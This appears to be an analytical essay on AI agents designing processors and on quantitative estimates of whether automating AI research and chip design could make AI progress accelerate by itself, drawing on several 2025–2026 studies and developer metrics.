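AI agents, which are language models that can run software and respond to the results, have begun trying to design whole processors. *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (2025) describes an agent that designed several simple processors. The agent wrote a blueprint, turned it into a circuit description, then tested and corrected its work. People had to help debug the designs, and the paper recommends keeping a human architect involved.

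A few months later, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) reported in *Design Conductor* that an agent from their company, Verkor, had done the whole job by itself in 12 hours. It started with 219 words of requirements and produced several versions of a processor that uses the open RISC-V instruction set. It wrote the circuit description and the tests, fixed errors, adjusted the design until it could run at 1.48 gigahertz, and ran the layout software. By Verkor's figures, the processor performs about as well on a standard benchmark as a low-cost Intel laptop processor from 2011.

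This covers far more steps than AlphaChip does, but the processor is tiny. Its layout is 70 micrometres on a side, so about 200 would fit in a square millimetre. The agent produced a file ready to send to a factory, but only making the chip can show for certain whether it works. Verkor did not give the same 219 words to a team of engineers, so we can't tell from the report how much time the agent saved. Many RISC-V designs are public, and the language models had probably seen some of them in training. The agent also relied on existing layout software, so it replaced the people who run these programs more than the programs themselves.

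Verkor has since reported that a second version built an accelerator for running AI models in 80 hours. *CHIA* (2026), which describes an open-source framework for research on AI-driven hardware design, cites this work. Such a chip is closer to a technology that improves itself, because it could in principle run the agents that design the next chip.

Other researchers leave more of the work to people. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person set the goals, proposed the main ideas for making the processor faster, approved the work and decided when to stop. The agents wrote the design, ran 115 simulations and 40 times fitted a version to an FPGA, a chip whose circuits software can rewire. They measured performance on the physical board in 4 runs. Tests on the board are stronger evidence than simulations that a design works, but the study isn't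 a controlled comparison with engineers either.

### Ricursive Intelligence

Goldie and Mirhoseini founded Ricursive Intelligence to pursue the loop directly. When it launched in December 2025, the company announced that it would use AI at every stage of chip design, so that AI models would design the chips used to train better AI models (Ricursive Intelligence, 2025). According to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares para que la IA* (2026), it first raised $35 million, then another $300 million a few months later, at a valuation of $4 billion.

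According to *AI ska ge snabbare chipdesign*, an article in the Swedish trade paper Elektroniktidningen, Ricursive would take over only after engineers have settled the specification and architecture, written the circuit description and verified it. It would speed up synthesis, placement, routing, power and timing analysis, and the final checks. Verkor's agent also attempts the earlier steps.

In October 2026 the founders said that their system optimises a whole chip at once, whereas engineers usually divide it into dozens of blocks. Goldie also said that if a chip took a week to design instead of six months to two years, companies could afford special chips for uses such as spacecraft and augmented reality. She did not claim that Ricursive had designed a chip in a week.

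Ricursive has published little that shows whether it can meet these aims. CIOL's *Ricursive’s $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips*, written soon after the second funding round, notes that the company had no chip on the market and no public benchmarks. Ricursive has since released Ripple-65B, a general-purpose version of the language model in its design platform. According to DonanımHaber's *Google'ın eski çip mimarları, sıfırdan çip tasarlayabilen yapay zekâ geliştirdi*, the company reports a score of 80.52 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, slightly ahead of a model almost eight times as large. But that benchmark tests programming and other work at a computer's command line, so the score is little evidence of how well the model designs chips.

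Press reports have exaggerated what AlphaChip did. Google DeepMind claimed that it produced layouts in hours instead of weeks or months. Infobae put the earlier time at months or years, and Elektroniktidningen reported that the development time of Google's chips fell from years to hours. Layout is only one step in developing a chip, so no TPU has gone from idea to factory in hours.

### If design took no time

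If AI eventually cut design time, including verification, to almost nothing, the length of the full cycle would depend on how long the other steps take.

Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* says that designing a chip for the most advanced processes takes 18 to 36 months. Sequoia has invested in Ricursive, so it has a reason to stress how slow design is. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, OpenAI and Broadcom started work on an AI chip in mid-2024 and reached tape-out in about 16 months, which the firm calls extremely fast. OpenAI presented the chip in June 2026, about eight months after tape-out.

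Google took longer over the second part. It taped out AlphaChip's layouts for Trillium in October 2022 and announced the chip in May 2024, 19 months later. Some of that time may have gone into testing, increasing production or waiting for a good moment to announce it. The table combines these durations, in months. The last column adds an assumed six months to the cycle, both before and after the change, for installing the chips in large numbers and training a new model on them.

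| Design and verification | Tape-out to announcement | Cycle now | Cycle with instant design | Speedup | Speedup with six months added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 24 | 8 | 3.0× | 2.1× |
| 36 | 8 | 44 | 8 | 5.5× | 3.6× |
| 18 | 19 | 37 | 19 | 1.9× | 1.7× |
| 36 | 19 | 55 | 19 | 2.9× | 2.4× |

Instant design would therefore make the full cycle roughly two to four times as fast. That is a large gain, since improvements can compound only once per cycle. But the gain can't be repeated, because fabrication and installation would then be the bottleneck.

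The speedups that AI has achieved so far would save much less time. If AlphaChip cuts six to eight weeks of placement to one day, a 24-month cycle becomes 6 to 8 percent shorter. This assumes that the rest of the project has to wait for placement, but engineers normally work on several parts of a chip at once.

Verification may also limit the gain. If it takes half of OpenAI's 16 months and AI can't shorten it, even instant design would only cut the cycle from 24 months to 16. Skipping some checks would be risky, because a serious error means making the chip again. If each attempt took eight months and half of them failed, a working chip would take two attempts, or 16 months, on average.

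A shorter development cycle doesn't necessarily bring new chips more often. Google taped out its v5e, v5p and Trillium TPUs about 13 months apart. Each must have taken longer than that from start to finish, so Google's teams were working on several chips at once. If design were instant, each new TPU would suit the AI models of about a year and a half before its release, instead of those of three to four and a half years before. That would make the chips more useful, but a company that released them three times as often would still have to wait for factories to develop smaller transistors, and would have fewer improvements to put into each chip.

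Faster design would also be cheaper. Sequoia puts the cost of designing a chip for a 3-nanometre process at $600 million to $650 million, of which roughly 50 to 70 percent is human labour. Without the labour, a design would cost $180 million to $325 million, so the same budget would pay for two or three designs instead of one. AI might then change the variety of chips more than how fast they improve. Companies could design separate chips for training models, running them and other tasks that now share a chip.

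## AI systems that help build AI systems

Unlike a chip, AI software does not have to be manufactured before it can help with the next version. A developer that finds a better way to train a model can use the improved model for further research as soon as training ends.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write that AI software may differ from chip design tools because it would do more of the work of improving itself. As AI takes over more research tasks, each improvement in AI speeds up a larger share of the research. They use "intelligence explosion" for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, but also staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, which are trying to automate their own research.

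The short cycle and the large share of the work are separate advantages. A short cycle makes each round of improvement come sooner, but it doesn't increase how much each round helps the next.

### Software, chip technology and chip production

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three loops. In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and the programs around a model. In the chip technology loop, AI does the kind of research that companies such as Nvidia and TSMC do. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories. The table gives Forethought's rough estimates for each loop once AI has taken over the work.

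| Loop | Delay in each cycle | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model, less for fine-tuning | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

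These percentages are judgements, and they leave out regulation and conflict. By these estimates, the fastest loop is the least likely to accelerate. Forethought explains that each doubling of hardware research has produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. For software, the estimates it cites range from 0.8 to 3.5 doublings of efficiency, with a central figure of 1.2 after adjustments.

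With a return of 1.2, growth in software would accelerate if a 1 percent improvement in AI helped research as much as a 0.83 percent (1/1.2) increase in the number of researchers. The threshold for chips was 0.19 percent, though the two figures are not quite comparable because the one for chips counts spending on equipment as well as people. They suggest that AI would have to do most of the work in software research before that loop could sustain itself, while a much smaller contribution might be enough in hardware.

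AI will probably still take over software research first, because the work is entirely digital and AI companies can record how their own staff do it. The effects of these loops can also add up. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75 percent for software and chip technology together, and at 90 percent for all three loops, so a weak software loop would not rule out a slower acceleration later.

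### What developers report

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have published several measures of how much AI contributes to their research. The table gives the figures as Chan et al. and Cunningham et al. report them.

| Measure | Developer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Share of approved code written by AI | Anthropic | From low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 |
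| Share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision | Anthropic | From about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August 2026 |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | Anthropic | About 8 times as many in spring 2026 as in 2024 |
| How often Claude made better research decisions than people | Anthropic | From 50% for models released in 2025 to 64% in April 2026 |
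| Share of research computing used to run AI for internal coding | OpenAI | Up 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 |

The 26 percent figure probably comes closest to measuring research as a whole. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that Anthropic divided its work on models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it and rated how far AI had automated it. The company published only the totals, so outsiders can't see which tasks AI had automated or check the ratings.

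None of these measures shows how much faster AI is improving. The closest are people's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. In the report that accompanied Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain. In a survey of technical workers by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, the answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues find the sizes of these estimates hard to interpret but the upward trend clear.

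### Why a share of code is not a loop strength

For decades, compilers have generated nearly all the instructions that computers run, but people still decide what a program should do. People also now write much larger programs than they could have written instruction by instruction, so the share of instructions that compilers generate is a poor measure of their share of the work of programming.

The same applies to AI that writes code. Suppose researchers spend 30 percent of their time coding, and AI takes over 80 percent of it. This frees 24 percent of their time, so they can do about 1.3 times as much. If they then spend a tenth of their original time checking the AI's code, they can do less than 1.2 times as much. They may well produce eight times as many lines of code, but extra code is worth less if the most useful programs would have been written anyway.

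The share of code written by AI also describes a single moment, while loop strength is how much research output changes when AI gets better, so code counts don't measure it. If AI wrote all of a company's code but better AI no longer helped the company's research, the share would be 100 percent and this part of the loop would have a strength of zero. At another company, AI might write only a fifth of the code but speed up research a lot with each new version.

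### The threshold of 15 percent

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate this response. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from the results of many tests. By their calculation, progress would accelerate by itself if each additional point made AI research about 15 percent more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive to meet this condition.

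The calculation multiplies three numbers, and growth accelerates if the product is greater than 1. One of these numbers is the return to research. In the data used, the efficiency of AI software tripled each year, while the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments each roughly tripled. Software therefore improved in proportion to research effort, which gives a return of 1.

Another is how much the index rises when software improves. Past models scored about 6.5 points higher for each *e*-fold (about 2.7-fold) increase in the computing power used to train them. Cunningham and colleagues assume that making software 2.7 times as efficient has the same effect, because a developer can then do as much with its existing chips as it could with 2.7 times as many.

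The last number, *x*, is the rise in research effort for each point on the index. The condition is then

1 × 6.5 × *x* > 1,

so *x* must be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

The estimate of the actual value starts in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster, so the estimate assumes no gain at the start. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If Anthropic's staff were right about the fourfold gain, *x* is (ln 4)/16, or about 0.09. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, research would have had to become almost 12 times as productive.

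The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, with both figures calculated as above.

| Assumption | Needed per point | Estimated per point |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 15% | 9% |
| Software efficiency grows 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold | 7% | 9% |
| Software efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 18% | 9% |
| AI doubles productivity instead of quadrupling it | 15% | 4% |
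| Half of the fourfold gain came in the last four points | 15% | 17% (for those four points) |

Cunningham and colleagues list the published estimates behind the first two alternative growth rates, and the higher rate is enough to reverse the result. They consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. If so, the loop is weaker than calculated. The fourfold gain also describes what people can do with AI, and people are only one input to research. Another weakness is that the staff were reporting on Mythos Preview, while the 16 points run up to a different model.

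The last row shows how an average can mislead. Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been rising, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If so, an average over 16 points could stay below the threshold even after the newest models had passed it.

Anthropic's figure of 26 percent allows a rough check. If AI-led work takes no staff time, and staff spend the time they save on equally useful work, the rise from 1 to 26 percent lets them do about 34 percent more. Sixteen points in about a year and a half is close to one a month, so the rise spanned roughly five points, and the gain was about 6 percent per point. Counting AI's help with the other 74 percent of the work would raise this estimate, while counting the time staff spend supervising AI would lower it. Like the published estimate, it is below 15 percent, but neither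 comes close to settling the question.

### If AI did all the research

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines what would happen after AI had taken over every task in AI research. If the software then became twice as efficient, the same chips could run twice as many AI researchers. Those researchers would improve the software further, and progress would accelerate if each doubling of research effort led to more than one doubling of efficiency.

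For evidence, Eth and Davidson compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. The computing power needed to train an image recognition system to a given level halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For language models, it halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, though this leaves out improvements made after the main training. The cost of running a language model of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months from late 2021, partly because hardware got cheaper and profit margins fell. They settle on a halving time of about six months for both training and running a model.

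Halving the compute needed for a task every six months makes software four times as efficient each year. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, according to figures that Tadepalli cites. If research effort grew at that rate, each doubling of effort brought about 1.7 doublings of efficiency. Tadepalli gives Eth and Davidson's range for this ratio as 1 to 4, and lists other central estimates of 1.89 for language models, 1.26 for computer vision and 0.83 for computer chess. Most of these estimates are above 1, but several have ranges that extend below it.

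The estimates may be too high because they come from years in which computing power also grew fast. Some inventions, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), help large models much more than small ones, so researchers might have gained less from them without ever larger computers. But most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training, and including these would raise the estimated return. Researchers are also hard to count. One set of estimates uses the number of people who published papers in a field, which leaves out those who contributed from neighbouring fields.

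Chan and colleagues average estimates for three fields of AI research and get a loop strength of 1.39, so each doubling of software quality would take 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half, so a year of today's progress would take five weeks.

In their average, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2.6. Economists usually assume that the rate at most doubles, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If the rate doubles and the return to research stays the same, the loop strength falls to 1.28 and the tenfold speedup takes 23 months. If the rate rises by only about 40 percent, the speedup takes 44 months. Progress accelerates in every case, but how quickly depends on the effect of adding researchers as well as on the return to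 research.

The AI workforce would also be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can produce about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that lasted up to a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, which they widen to a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems and that no computing power goes to customers.

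A large number of AI systems doing research may contribute less than the number suggests. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. People who had worked on the same problem estimated that their labour cost about $2,500 for each one percent gain. The agents' first improvements cost less, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. The agents' result comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence about AI research in general, but it shows how easy improvements can run out as effort increases.

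### Experiments and retraining

AI systems that do research need computing power to test their ideas as well as to think. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments. If AI multiplied the number of researchers but not the number of chips, most of the researchers could end up waiting for results.

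More efficient software does not necessarily solve this. Suppose a developer tests ideas on models one hundredth the size of its largest. If software becomes ten times as efficient, each test needs a tenth as much computing. But the developer can then also train a model ten times as large, and if it keeps its test models at one hundredth of that size, each test needs as much computing as before. The same chips would support the same number of tests, however many AI researchers there were.

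Nobody knows whether tests have to grow in this way. If they do, Chan and colleagues say, the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI might get better at this. A developer with fixed computing power would also have more reason to look for methods that work on a small scale. Cunningham and colleagues point out that past research may have favoured methods suited to large models because computing power was growing.

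Retraining is the other main delay, because training a leading model can take three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' example of a tenfold speedup, the ninth doubling takes only about two weeks. If every doubling had to wait for a new three-month training run, progress could become only one and a half times as fast as it is today. A developer could combine several doublings in one run, but its AI researchers would then have to find them all without a better model.

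Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient training can also make the runs shorter. But a developer can't use the same gain both to shorten a run and to improve the model. With software ten times as efficient, it could cut a 90-day run to 9 days and get a model no better than before. It could instead keep the run at 90 days and gain about 15 points on Epoch's index, by Cunningham and colleagues' figures. If it split the gain evenly, the run would take 28 days and add about 7.5 points. Developers can also keep improving a finished model without training a new one, though it is unclear how far that can go. Ord expects that software will eventually be unable to shorten training any further.

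### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Eth and Davidson treat more AI researchers as a substitute for better ones. Ord objects that a model in which only efficiency improves describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. A developer could run ever more copies of a mediocre AI researcher and still be unable to do some of the work.

In a paper from October 2026, Tadepalli separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Getting better at a task AI can already do also counts as efficiency. He finds that progress accelerates by itself only if both improve fast enough, and that neither can make up for the other.

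If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people must still do limit research output. Under his formula and his main assumption about how far one task can replace another, even unlimited computing power would raise output only about sixfold when AI can do half the tasks, and about 370-fold when it can do 90 percent. If only capability improves, a fixed AI workforce has to cover more and more tasks. A developer with 1,000 people and enough chips to do the work of another 1,000 could never get more than the work of 2,000 people, however many tasks its AI learned.

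Each kind of progress has its own return, which must be above 1. Tadepalli estimates the return for efficiency by dividing its yearly growth rate, 0.92, by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86, which gives 1.07. Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks, so he uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that AI completes half the time. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of its growth to software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he infers that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. This gives a return of 3.45 for capability.

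To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published estimates. In 49 percent of the draws, both returns were above 1. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too poor to support one. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of the draws. Both returns were above 1 in 85 percent of the draws in the fastest fifth for efficiency growth and in none of those in the slowest fifth. Better data on how quickly AI is becoming cheaper to run would therefore help more than better data on anything else in his model.

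That finding comes from a model that counts the computing power used to run AI researchers but not the computing power they need for experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of experiments would stop the loop. The high return for capability also depends on the assumption that AI can do every task up to a certain length. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can solve in hours or days. If AI remains unable to do some tasks, however short they are, the share left to people will stop shrinking.

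A few tasks that always needed people would eventually prevent acceleration, but perhaps only after enormous progress. If 5 percent of tasks were like this, AI could raise research output up to about 2,000-fold, according to Tadepalli's formula and his main assumption. If no task could replace another, the limit would be 20-fold.
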